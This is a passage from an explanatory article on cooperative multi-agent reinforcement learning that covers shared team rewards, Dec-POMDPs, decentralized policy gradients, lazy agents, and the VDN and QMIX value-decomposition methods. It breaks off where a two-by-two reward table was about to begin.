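# Shared team reward in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, and whether agents learn the team's objective

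## What is a shared team reward, and what would it mean to learn the team's objective?

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn to act together. Each agent sees part of the situation and controls only its own actions, but all of them train on the same team reward, a single score for their combined actions. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) gives self-driving cars, traffic signals and factories with many interacting parts as settings where such problems arise.

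Such a team shares a goal in the sense that its members are trained on the same reward. It is harder to tell whether the trained team, or any one member of it, can also be described as having that goal, because a neural network can earn a high score without containing any representation of the score.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment then changes state and produces a numerical reward. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it has seen so far into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from the present step onward, with a reward $k$ steps later multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Training searches for a policy with a high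 expected return.

One family of methods gets there through a *value function*, an estimate of the return to expect from a given situation. Q-learning, the best-known member of the family, keeps an estimate $Q(h,a)$ of the return that follows action $a$ after history $h$, where the history is the agent's record of its past actions and observations. After every step it moves the estimate a little way toward the reward that has just arrived plus the best value it expects next:

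$$Q(h,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(h,a) + \alpha\,y, \qquad \text{where } y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(h',b)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small step size, $h'$ is the history one step later, and $b$ ranges over the actions available to the agent at that point. The agent takes the action with the highest $Q$, so it doesn't need to learn a policy separately.

*Policy gradient* methods represent the policy as a neural network and adjust its weights so that actions followed by a high return become more likely. Returns are noisy, so most versions train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate value. The policy network (the *actor*) then learns from the difference between the outcome and the critic's prediction.

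Both families use the reward only in the update. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore distinguishes the agent from the learning algorithm. The algorithm uses rewards to compare policies, while the policy takes in only observations and past actions, so a trained agent can run in an environment that gives no reward.

### A team and its reward

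Fetch, a two-player grid game that Sunehag and colleagues designed, is an example of the team version. Both players start on the same side of a small map, and the pick-up point is on the opposite side. A player who picks up the item scores 3 points for the team, and a player who brings it back to the drop point scores another 5. The item then reappears at the pick-up point, where either player can take it. The best strategy is to alternate, so that one player reaches the pick-up point just as the other reaches the drop point. Each player sees only four squares ahead and two to either side, so for much of the game neither can see the other.

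The standard model of problems like this is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of:

- a set of $n$ agents (two in Fetch);
- a set of states, with probabilities for the starting state. A Fetch state records where the players stand, which way they face and who has the item;
- a set of actions for each agent. Fetch has eight: four steps, two rotations, standing still, and a beam that only lights up some squares. One action from each agent makes a *joint action* $\mathbf{a}$;
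- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the joint action;
- a reward function $R(s,\mathbf{a})$, one number for the whole team, which depends on the state and on everybody's actions;
- a set of possible observations for each agent, here the views through its little window;
- an observation function, which gives the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action has led to a new state;
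- a horizon (the number of steps in an episode), a discount factor, or both.

The definition is broad enough that recent work described by Amato applies it to teams of language models, treating the prompt as the observation and a complete response as the action.

A solution is a *joint policy*, meaning one policy per agent. If $h_i$ is agent $i$'s own history and $\mathbf{h}$ is everyone's histories together, the probability of a joint action is a product:

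$$\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

The product form makes the joint policy decentralized. Agent 1's factor depends only on agent 1's history, so what agent 2 sees can affect agent 1's move only by changing what agent 1 sees.

The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected team return, which Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, define as a discounted sum of team rewards over the $T$ steps of an episode. With $r_t$ for the team reward at step $t$, it is

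$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}\,\big]$$

No term in this sum belongs to any one agent. The *team optimum* is the joint policy with the highest $J$ among those with the product form, in which each agent acts only on its own limited view. Finding it exactly is infeasible for all but small problems. The problem can be solved in polynomial time for a single agent that sees the full state, but the finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which means roughly that the work can grow doubly exponentially. Learning algorithms have weaker goals, and as of September 2026 Amato knew of no multi-agent method guaranteed to reach the team optimum under partial observability.

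### One controller, separate learners, or a mixture

The most direct way to train a team is to treat it as a single agent. A central controller receives all the observations and chooses the joint action, so any single-agent method can be used. But if each of $n$ agents has $|U|$ actions, the controller has to choose among $|U|^n$ joint actions. Fetch has only 64, but eight agents with ten actions each have $10^8$, and plain Q-learning has to find the best of them at every step. The number of possible joint observations grows in the same way.

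Designers can avoid evaluating every combination of actions by choosing one agent's action at a time, taking the earlier choices into account. Eight agents with ten actions each then require 80 evaluations. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, controls all its units through one central agent and samples its actions sequentially. The Multi-Agent Transformer, a 2022 method, chooses actions one agent at a time. But each agent must know the earlier choices, so the team still needs a central controller or constant communication when it runs.

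Training a central controller and then splitting it into separate policies for the agents usually doesn't work either, because a central policy may make one agent's move depend on what another agent sees. Amato calculates that with four agents, four actions, five observations and histories of length ten, there are about $10^{23{,}517{,}968}$ decentralized policies, while the number of centralized policies is about ten to a power that has 29 digits. A controller that sees everything can outscore the best team of agents acting on their own observations, so a team that scores lower than such a controller may still be doing as well as its members' observations allow.

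Independent learners are at the other extreme. Each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own history and the team reward, and treats its teammates as part of the environment. This scales easily and works better than one might expect, but each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn. An agent also can't always tell what earned the reward. In Fetch, a player facing a blank wall can receive five points because its partner has just reached the drop point out of sight.

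Centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) is the usual compromise. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm can use any information, including every agent's observations, the true state and the teammates' networks. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies VDN, QMIX, COMA and MAPPO, the methods that dominate the literature, as CTDE. VDN and QMIX learn a value for the whole team and build it from per-agent terms. COMA and MAPPO train a critic with access to every agent's information and use it to improve actors that lack that access. The idea predates the field, since economists studying team decisions in the 1950s derived a plan for the whole team and then assigned each member a part. Amato remarks that nobody seems to have formally defined CTDE, and applies the term to any coordination in learning that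 is missing at execution.

By that definition, CTDE includes *parameter sharing*, in which all the agents use one network. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how every agent's experience adjusts this network and every agent uses it to make decisions. The agents can still behave differently because they receive different observations, and designers often add an identifying number to each agent's input so that the network can learn separate roles.

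*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tradeoff between sharing one network among all agents and giving each agent its own. A shared network makes better use of data. Separate networks specialize better, but their number grows with the number of agents, and they usually take longer to converge. The experiments in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) are consistent with this. Sharing helped in a traffic environment where all the agents were alike, and it was less effective in three environments where the agents had specialized roles.

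Agents that share weights have the same function from histories to actions, which is different from sharing a purpose. If that function amounts to "carry things home", then every agent carries things home, but sharing the weights adds nothing about the team to the function.

### Three claims about a trained team

Saying that a team "has learned the team's objective" can mean any of three things:

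1. Training optimizes team return. The algorithm adjusts the agents' policies so as to raise $J(\pi)$.
2. The joint policy behaves as a single optimizer of team return would, given what each agent can see.
3. Each agent represents team return, or pursues it. Something inside the agent tracks how well the team will do, or the agent picks its actions according to their effect on that.

(Even the last of these is really two claims. A network's internal state might carry information about the team's future score that has no influence on its actions.)

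Fetch shows how much the three can differ. Suppose training stops at a joint policy in which one player does all the carrying and the other stands aside, a version of the "lazy agent" problem. If the walk between the two points takes $d$ steps, the lone carrier earns the team 8 points every $2d$ steps, while two alternating players would earn 8 points every $d$ steps. The team therefore earns half of what it could, even though the algorithm was training it to increase team return throughout.

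On an open map, leaving collisions aside, a team can reach the best score even if each player has learned only to go to the pick-up point and wait when empty-handed, and to go to the drop point when carrying the item. At the start, both players walk to the pick-up point. Whoever arrives first takes the item to the drop point while the other waits. When the item reappears, the waiting player takes it, and by the time that player has delivered it, the first has walked back. The players therefore alternate in the way that Sunehag and colleagues describe as optimal. The pair acts as a single optimizer of the team score would, although neither player contains any estimate of that score.

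Another player's network might estimate the team's future points and pick whichever action raises the estimate. On the same map, this player makes the same moves and collects the same rewards as one without such an estimate. The training algorithm uses only the histories, actions and rewards, so the team reward doesn't favor either player. If training reliably produces one kind, something else must be the cause, perhaps the size of the network or the variety of situations it met. More variety in training doesn't by itself determine which kind results. On a map with one narrow corridor, somebody has to back out to let a loaded partner through, but a player that doesn't estimate the score can learn to back out whenever it meets someone, as one more habit.

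Two players who both aim at the team score can still fail to coordinate. When they meet in the corridor, each may back out for the other, and then both may come forward again. Amato gives a simpler example, in which two agents have two actions each and the team does best whenever their choices match. Each agent then assigns equal value to its two actions, so the pair can't use those values to choose which match to settle on.

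Outside toy examples, too, team return is a coarse guide to what a team has learned. Cardei and colleagues built a job-allocation game in which two agents clash if they pick the same job. The nearer agent keeps the job and the other loses a turn. The researchers compared trained methods in pairs, and in 121 of 276 comparisons the average returns were within 1% of each other. In 38 of those 121, one method forced at least twice as much idling as the other. Clashes seem to have little effect on return in this game, since adding a penalty for them during training cut the clash rate by 4% to 22%, depending on the method, but changed the task return by less than 0.4%. More generally, when two ways of behaving earn nearly the same team reward, the reward gives agents little incentive to learn one over the other. These differences are in visible behavior, which is much easier to compare than what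 goes on inside the agents.

The claim about joint behavior can at least be made exact. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as a collective agent when we can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. Their opening example is the actor and critic inside a single reinforcement learner. The actor chooses actions that the critic scores highly, and the critic is trained to make its scores match the reward. Neither part is maximizing reward, but together they behave as though they were, and the paper argues that a single reward-maximizing agent is a valid simplification of the pair. The two Fetch carriers look like the same kind of case.

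Jørgensen and colleagues also point out that such descriptions can be trivially true, since anything maximizes a utility that never varies. For non-trivial agency, they therefore require the supposed agent's behavior to differ under at least two settings of the mechanisms around it.

In a trained team, telling a carrier from a player that aims at the team score requires changing something the players can see or examining their networks. If we change Fetch's rewards and retrain the team, the players will tend to follow the new rewards, which is evidence about the training algorithm. If we change the rewards without retraining, both kinds of player will behave as before, because the reward was never among their inputs.

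## Is training on a shared reward one optimization or many?

With the simplest policy gradient method, training on a shared reward is one optimization, even though each agent adjusts its own policy from its own history. The agents' combined updates are exactly the update that a central algorithm would make to the joint policy. The derivation is short, and it also shows which changes to the method mean the result no longer holds.

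### How the gradient splits between agents

Write $\theta_i$ for the weights of agent $i$'s policy and $\theta$ for all the agents' weights together. An episode $\tau$ includes everything that happens, even states that nobody sees, and $G(\tau)$ is its team return. The expected team return is an average over possible episodes:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} P_\theta(\tau)\, G(\tau)$$

The weights affect only how likely each episode is. Since the gradient of $\log P$ is the gradient of $P$ divided by $P$, we can replace $\nabla P_\theta$ with $P_\theta \nabla \log P_\theta$, and the gradient of $J$ becomes an average that an algorithm can estimate by running episodes:

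$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)\,\big]$$

The probability of an episode is a product. Its factors are the probability of the starting state, the environment's transitions and observations, and every agent's choice at every step. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

$$\log P_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \pi_j(a_{j,t}\mid h_{j,t}) + \text{(environment terms)}$$

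The environment terms contain no weights, and agent $j$'s terms contain only $\theta_j$. Differentiating with respect to $\theta_i$ therefore removes everything except agent $i$'s own choices:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})\; G(\tau)\Big]$$

To compute this, a learner needs agent $i$'s history and the shared return. It doesn't need a model of the environment or any record of what the teammates did. (Most implementations multiply each step's term by the return from that step onward, because an action can't affect rewards that have already arrived.)

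The full gradient of $J$ is these pieces stacked into one vector. If every agent takes a step of size $\alpha$ along its own piece, the team takes a step of size $\alpha$ along the gradient of team return.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this method, REINFORCE, for a single neural network whose units produce random outputs. Every unit receives the same broadcast reward and adjusts its own weights, and Williams calls each unit "itself a learning agent". Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2000), in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, extended the idea to agents with different observations. They proved that when the joint policy is a product of separate policies, distributed and joint gradient ascent make the same updates at every step, given the same starting weights and data. The agents don't need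 to know each other's choices, but they must all learn at the same time.

The product form rules out some joint policies. Peshkin and colleagues imagine a diet that is best with vodka and pickles 10% of the time and milk and cereal the other 90%. If separate controllers pick the drink and the food independently, with those probabilities, 18% of the meals are mismatched. This particular restriction matters less than it may seem, because, as Amato notes, every Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic.

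Parameter sharing restricts the joint policy further. When all the agents use one network, the sum of their gradients is still the gradient of $J$, but only over joint policies that a single network can produce. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which each of $n$ agents picks 0 or 1, and the team scores only if the first half all pick one number and the second half all pick the other. Agents with separate policies can score every time, but identical agents that can't tell which half they belong to score with probability at most $2/2^n$, or 1 in 128 for eight agents. Adding an identifying number to each agent's input would remove this obstacle.

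### Where the ascent stops

Gradient ascent stops making progress at a local optimum, where no small change to the weights raises the return. In game theory, the stopping point is instead an equilibrium of the team game, where no agent can raise the return by changing its policy alone. The team optimum is both a local optimum and an equilibrium, but other points can be only one of the two.

Peshkin and colleagues proved that some local optima aren't equilibria. With one agent's weights fixed, the return can have two peaks as a function of the other agent's weights, and gradient ascent can stop at the lower one. At an equilibrium, no change by a single agent, however large, can improve the return, but here the second agent could improve it by switching to the weights at the higher peak.

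They also argue that every strict equilibrium, where any change by one agent lowers the return, is a local optimum. But their proof considers only one agent's change at a time, which isn't enough in general. Suppose one agent sets $x$, the other sets $y$, and the expected return is $-x^2 - y^2 + 3xy$. At $x = y = 0$, either agent lowers the return by moving alone, but if both move to $t$, the return rises to $t^2$. The claim does hold in one-shot games where the agents adjust their choice probabilities directly, because a small change by one agent causes a loss proportional to its size, while any gain from two agents changing together is proportional to the product of their changes, which is much smaller.

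*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) shows that the gap Peshkin and colleagues found disappears when agents are interchangeable and all play the same strategy.

A small game shows how ascent can approach a poor equilibrium and still escape. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which earns the team 5, and a risky branch, where both agents then pick one of two actions. The team earns 10 if the picks match and loses 10 if they differ. While the second agent picks at random, the risky branch is worth 0 on average, so the first agent does best to play safe. The second agent can't improve the result alone either, because its picks have no effect while the first agent plays safe.

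In the runs by Peshkin and colleagues, the agents typically moved toward this equilibrium at first, but all ten runs ended close to the maximum of 10. The policy formula keeps every action's probability above zero, so the first agent still took the risky branch occasionally, and the second agent could still gain a little by settling on one action. Once it had settled, the risky branch was worth more than the safe one.

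The same learners also played soccer on a 6-by-5 grid, two of them against one opponent with a fixed strategy. Each saw only who had the ball and what was in the four neighboring squares. They did considerably better than a central Q-learner restricted to the same two views, partly because they could randomize. In informal tests against a defender and more than two attackers, the ascent reached a much less useful policy, in which the learners mostly ran to the front of their own goal and stayed there.

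### What breaks the equivalence

Unequal learning rates are among the mildest ways that practical methods depart from plain policy gradient. Williams proved that as long as every rate is positive, the average update is in a direction that increases expected return wherever the gradient isn't zero. This direction is exactly that of the gradient when the rates are equal. Unequal rates move the fast learners' parameters relatively further and may lead the team to a different local optimum, but small steps still raise the return on average.

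Large steps are more dangerous. Kuba, Chen and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose a number and the reward is the product of the two. Each agent draws its number from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and learns the mean. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625. Each agent then makes the best change it can within a "trust region", a cap on how far a policy may move in one update. Here the cap lets each mean shift by up to 1. If only the first agent moves, its mean goes to 0.75 and the expected reward rises to 0.1875. If only the second moves, its mean goes to −0.75 and the expected reward rises by the same amount. If both move, the expected reward falls to −0.5625.

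Small gradient steps from the same starting point would have raised the return, so the steps were too large. PPO, the algorithm behind MAPPO, limits step size by clipping the update, but MAPPO clips each agent's update separately, which doesn't guarantee that the combined change is an improvement. Kuba, Chen and colleagues obtain a guarantee by updating the agents one after another, with each update taking the earlier ones into account.

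Many methods store past episodes in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, but those episodes show how teammates used to behave. The equivalence also requires the agents to learn from the same episodes, and they don't if each draws its own samples. Amato reports that an early team of deep Q-learners performed worse with replay than without it, so its designers turned replay off. A later method sets shared random seeds in advance, so that the agents all draw the same episode and time step from their separate buffers.

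In actor-critic methods, a biased critic can also make the update deviate from the gradient of $J$, because the critic's estimate replaces the sampled return. Amato warns about critics that use only the true state of a partially observable environment. Two teams can reach the same state with different histories and then act differently, so a value based on the state alone can be wrong for both. If the critics are unbiased, the expected gradient is the same whether each agent has its own critic or all agents share a centralized one.

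Independent Q-learning doesn't follow the gradient of $J$. Each agent estimates the value of its own actions, averaged over its teammates' actions in its data, including their random exploratory moves. As the teammates learn, those averages change. In the branching game, the risky branch is worth 0 to the first agent while its partner picks at random and 10 once the partner has settled on an action that the first agent can match. An estimate that was accurate early in training is then off by 10, even though the rules and rewards haven't changed.

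The environment is stationary for the team as a whole, but a learner that treats its teammates as part of the environment faces non-stationarity, because their behavior changes as they learn. Joint gradient ascent avoids this problem in principle because it adjusts all the agents' weights. According to Amato, policy gradient learners converge to a local optimum under mild assumptions, while independent Q-learners may not converge. It is an open question which assumptions would make independent Q-learners converge, and to what.

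Some variants of Q-learning use optimistic value estimates. Distributed Q-learning never lowers an estimate, assuming that a bad outcome was probably a teammate's exploratory mistake. In a fully observable game without chance events, it learns the same values as a central Q-learner. But when the environment itself is random, it treats a lucky outcome as one the agent can always repeat. Hysteretic Q-learning is a compromise that lowers estimates more slowly than it raises them.

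### The right direction, buried in noise

Even when the update is correct on average, one episode may tell an agent very little about its own action. Take $n$ agents that each choose +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip, and let the team reward be the sum of their choices. For every agent, +1 is better than −1 by exactly 2 points, whatever the others do. Each choice has variance 1, so the team reward has variance $n$. The covariance between agent $i$'s choice and the team reward $r$ is 1, since $a_i$ is independent of every other term in the sum. The correlation is therefore

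$$\operatorname{corr}(a_i, r) = \frac{1}{1 \cdot \sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose each agent independently picks +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the team reward is the sum of their choices. The correlation between one agent's choice and the reward is 0.71 with two agents and 0.1 with a hundred. Squaring it gives the share of the reward's variance that comes from that agent's choice, which falls from a half to 1%. In the team of a hundred, an agent that picks −1 still receives a positive reward about 42% of the time, and plain REINFORCE then makes −1 more likely.

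These mistakes cancel out over many episodes. The probabilities of an agent's actions sum to 1, so the average of $\nabla \log \pi_i$ is zero, and any part of the reward that the agent's action doesn't affect adds nothing to the expected update. An agent needs about $4(n-1)$ episodes for the 2-point difference to reach twice its standard error, which is 4 episodes with one teammate and nearly 400 with 99.

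Sunehag and colleagues use the term *spurious rewards* for rewards that come from teammates' unobserved behavior, such as the five points a Fetch player receives while facing a blank wall. They give these rewards as a reason independent learners often fail.

The linear growth in the coin-flip example also appears in more general results. Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in the worst case, algorithms that learn only from a global reward need a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of agents, $n$. With suitable local rewards, the number of examples can grow as slowly as $\log n$. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, compared two estimates of the same gradient, one using the value of the joint action and the other using the value of the agent's own action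 averaged over what its teammates might do. Their bound on the first estimate's extra variance grows linearly with the number of agents.

Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured the variance of the standard gradient estimate in a one-step game where each agent sends one unit of demand to one of several resources and all share a penalty for congestion. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. They also trained teams to assign computing jobs to servers. With two agents, MAPPO and independent PPO did about as well as their own method, which gives each agent extra guidance from a model of efficient server use. With ten agents, the two standard methods scored about −29 and the guided one −9.7, even though the standard methods trained for two and a half times as many episodes. The guidance also supplies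 knowledge about the task, so lower variance may not account for the whole difference.

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analyzes a simple game with two actions per agent in which the chance that a sampled gradient step points in a useful direction falls exponentially with the number of agents. The variance of the gradient estimate falls too. Both can happen when the team earns a reward only if every agent makes the right choice, because almost every episode then returns zero and leaves the agents' policies unchanged. Low variance therefore doesn't guarantee that the agents are learning much.

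### The lazy agent

Sunehag and colleagues illustrate the lazy agent with a two-player soccer team whose reward is the number of goals. One player has become the better scorer. When the weaker player shoots, the result is worse on average, so that player learns to avoid shooting. Suppose the better player scores on 30% of shots and the weaker one on 10%. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of passing, the team scores 0.2 fewer goals on average, so the gradient correctly favors passing. The weaker player might have reached 40% with practice, but it gets no practice once it stops shooting.

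So laziness can result from following the gradient correctly. Sunehag and colleagues also observed it in teams under one central controller, where one player was active and the other did little, so it doesn't require separate learners. In the free-riding that economists study, people save themselves effort at the group's expense. Laziness here is not quite the same, because the lazy player's only reward is the team's and it has no effort of its own to save.

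A 2026 survey of language-model teams, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, nevertheless classifies the problem as free-riding and calls it a direct analogue of the older one. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a case in ReMA, a system in which one agent plans and monitors the solution while another does the reasoning. The final answer earns a single reward, which the algorithm applies to every turn of the conversation. To measure an agent's influence, they blocked the model's attention to one message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed.

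Both agents had substantial influence before training. Afterwards the reasoning agent had much less, and it often returned blanks or repeated the planner's text. The score on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, fell from 75.0 to 74.4, a difference of only three problems. The measurements of influence are therefore much better evidence of laziness than the score is.

The shared reward and ReMA's training objective may both contribute to the laziness. The objective divides each conversation's contribution by its number of turns, so when two conversations succeed equally, the shorter one has more effect per turn. Conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter early in training. When Zhang and colleagues removed the division, the laziness lessened but didn't disappear.

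Sunehag and colleagues suggest sharing weights to protect against lazy agents. Two players with the same network and no role labels behave identically when their histories are the same, so neither can become permanently weaker. ReMA's agents also share weights, but each has a different prompt that acts as a role label, so one role could still become lazy.

### What each agent has to learn

Under the conditions above, learners together carry out a single optimization of team return, even if they never exchange messages. This supports the claim that training optimizes the team's objective, but it doesn't guarantee that the team reaches the optimum. It also requires very little of the agents themselves.

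The soccer learners learned to cooperate even though they had no memory and didn't know where they stood in relation to the goal. When Peshkin and colleagues removed the option to pass, the team did significantly worse against both an opponent that chased the ball and one that guarded the goal, so the two learners had come to rely on each other. Peshkin and colleagues think that each probably passed whenever it met the opponent, in which case the cooperation came from a reflex.

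In Williams's networks, an even simpler case, each unit is a member of a team with a shared reward, and the same mathematics applies. A unit that adds up its inputs and produces a random output cannot represent an estimate of the network's expected reward, but the units' combined updates still follow the gradient of that reward on average. A large neural network can represent such an estimate, but the gradient result does not show whether training produces one.

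## How do VDN and QMIX split the team's value among agents?

VDN and QMIX both compute a separate score for each agent and combine the scores into one estimate of the team's value, which they train using only the shared team reward. VDN adds the scores, while QMIX combines them through a small neural network. After training, each agent keeps only its own scoring function and takes the action with the highest score.

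### VDN: one error for everyone

VDN stands for value-decomposition network. Sunehag and colleagues assume that the team's action value is approximately a sum:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

A neural network computes each $Q_i$ from agent $i$'s own history. Training is ordinary Q-learning applied to the sum. The target $y$ is the team reward plus the discounted best value of $Q_{tot}$ at the next step, and the algorithm adjusts all the networks to reduce $(y - Q_{tot})^2$. The correction that reaches agent $i$'s score is proportional to

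$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial Q_i}\,(y - Q_{tot})^2 = 2\,(y - Q_{tot})$$

The right-hand side is the same for every agent, but the agents' scores come to differ because training applies the same error to different histories and actions.

This reduces the problem of spurious rewards. When a Fetch player facing a blank wall receives 5 points for its partner's delivery, an independent learner raises the value of whatever it was doing. In VDN, the partner's score is usually already high, because a loaded player near the drop point can expect 5 points. The sum of the two scores is then about right, so the error is close to zero and the idle player's score hardly changes. Early in training, before the partner's score predicts the delivery, both scores rise. But the idle player often faces the same wall when no points arrive, and those errors lower its score again.

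In the coin-flip game, each agent picks +1 or −1 and the team reward is the sum. If every agent's score for an action equals the number it picks, the scores add up to the reward in every episode. The error then no longer includes the noise from teammates, which makes up 99% of the reward's variance in a team of a hundred.

Training doesn't force $Q_i$ to equal the points that agent $i$ expects to earn. If we add 3 to all of one agent's scores and subtract 3 from all of its partner's, the total and both agents' choices stay the same, so an error computed from the total is the same for both versions. Sunehag and colleagues don't require the terms to be action values for any particular reward. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, call the terms utility functions because no single term estimates an expected return.

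In VDN, the difference between agent $i$'s scores for two actions estimates how much the team value would change if agent $i$ switched from one to the other while its teammates' actions stayed fixed. The teammates' terms are the same in both sums, so they cancel.

### What VDN learned in Fetch

Sunehag and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, which were Fetch on three maps, Switch on three maps, and Checkers. In Switch, two players start at opposite ends of a map, and each has to reach a goal at the other end to score a point for the team. Some maps have narrow corridors, so one player may have to back out to let the other through. In Checkers, a wall of lemons separates the players from the apples. The team gains 10 points when one player eats an apple and loses 10 when that player eats a lemon, but it gains or loses only 1 point when the other player does so. The second player should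 therefore eat lemons to clear a path and leave the apples to its teammate.

"Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning" compared nine architectures: an independent learner, two centralized controllers, and six versions of VDN with different combinations of shared weights, role labels and connections between the agents' networks. Each architecture trained on each task ten times, for 50,000 episodes a run. Averaged over the tasks, all six versions of VDN did much better than the independent learner and both controllers. The controller that also split its value into a sum did better than the other controller and the independent learner.

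Value decomposition alone did not eliminate lazy agents. On the Fetch map with one corridor, plain VDN still produced a lazy agent, while VDN with shared weights and role labels learned the task perfectly. Sharing weights hurt performance in Checkers, where one player's rewards are ten times the other's.

Sunehag and colleagues also plotted the scores of one trained team during a game of Fetch. The total rose before each pick-up and drop-off and fell just afterwards. Each player's term mostly tracked that player's own pick-ups and drop-offs. In the moment they highlight, the second player's term spiked just before that player dropped off an item. The environment gave both players the same reward for every event, so the split came entirely from learning.

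That is one plot of one team, but the training method explains why such a split should appear. The second player's history contains good evidence that a delivery is close, and its distant partner's history contains none, so the error shrinks fastest when the predicted value goes into the second player's term. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2023) describes VDN as assigning credit according to how well an agent's state and action predict the team's return. Because predicting a return isn't the same as causing it, a player who merely watches a delivery could end up with part of the 5 points in its own term. This does little harm as long as the extra amount is the same for all of the watcher's actions, because it then doesn't change which action scores highest.

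### When separate choices add up to the best joint choice

A VDN agent can act alone because the sum is largest when every term is largest. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, gave the general condition a name, Individual-Global-Max (IGM):

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1,a_1),\;\dots,\;\arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n,a_n)\Big)$$

If each agent picks its highest-scored action, the team has picked the joint action with the highest $Q_{tot}$, which is an estimate of the team's value. This condition doesn't imply that the estimate is accurate.

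IGM also reduces the computation needed for training. Every Q-learning update needs the best joint action at the next step, and IGM lets the agents find it by choosing separately, without a search through every combination. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) applies the same idea to a single agent whose action has many parts, mainly because it makes the maximum easier to compute.

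### QMIX: a mixing network that can only go up

QMIX keeps VDN's separate agent networks but replaces the sum. It has three components:

- **Agent networks.** Each takes the agent's current observation and previous action, has a memory of earlier ones, and outputs a score for every action.
- **A mixing network.** It takes the scores of the agents' chosen actions and outputs $Q_{tot}$. All its weights are zero or positive, so raising any agent's score can never lower the team's value.
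- **Hypernetworks.** These are networks whose outputs serve as another network's weights. They take the true state of the environment and produce the mixing network's weights, with an absolute value at the end to prevent negative ones.

QMIX feeds the state to the hypernetworks because, if it went straight into the mixing network, the non-negative weights would force the team's value to rise with every feature of the state, including, say, the enemy's health. With hypernetworks, the value can depend on the state in any way, but it must still rise with each agent's score. The loss is the same squared error as in VDN. After training, designers can discard the mixing network and hypernetworks, since agents need only their own networks to act.

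The restriction on the weights amounts to a condition on derivatives, called monotonicity:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove in a few lines that monotonicity gives IGM. Write $f$ for the mixing function in the current state and $\bar a_i$ for agent $i$'s own best-scored action. Start from any joint action and replace the agents' actions with $\bar a_1, \bar a_2, \dots$ one at a time. No replacement lowers an agent's score, so none lowers $f$:

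$$f\big(Q_1(a_1), Q_2(a_2), \dots, Q_n(a_n)\big) \le f\big(Q_1(\bar a_1), Q_2(a_2), \dots, Q_n(a_n)\big) \le \dots \le f\big(Q_1(\bar a_1), Q_2(\bar a_2), \dots, Q_n(\bar a_n)\big)$$

The joint action $(\bar a_1,\dots,\bar a_n)$ therefore has a $Q_{tot}$ at least as high as any other. Where a weight is zero, other joint actions may tie with it. The proof also covers VDN, because a sum is monotonic.

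Limited observations can still prevent a good fit to the team's value. Suppose an agent's best action depends on a light that only its teammate can see. The agent's scores rank its actions in the same order whether the light is on or off, and no monotonic mixing network can reverse that order, even though the hypernetworks receive the light's state as input.

### A sure 7 or a possible 8

A two-by-two table is enough to show what QMIX can represent and VDN can't. Two agents each choose A or B. The rows are the first agent's choice, the columns are the second's, and the entries are the team reward:

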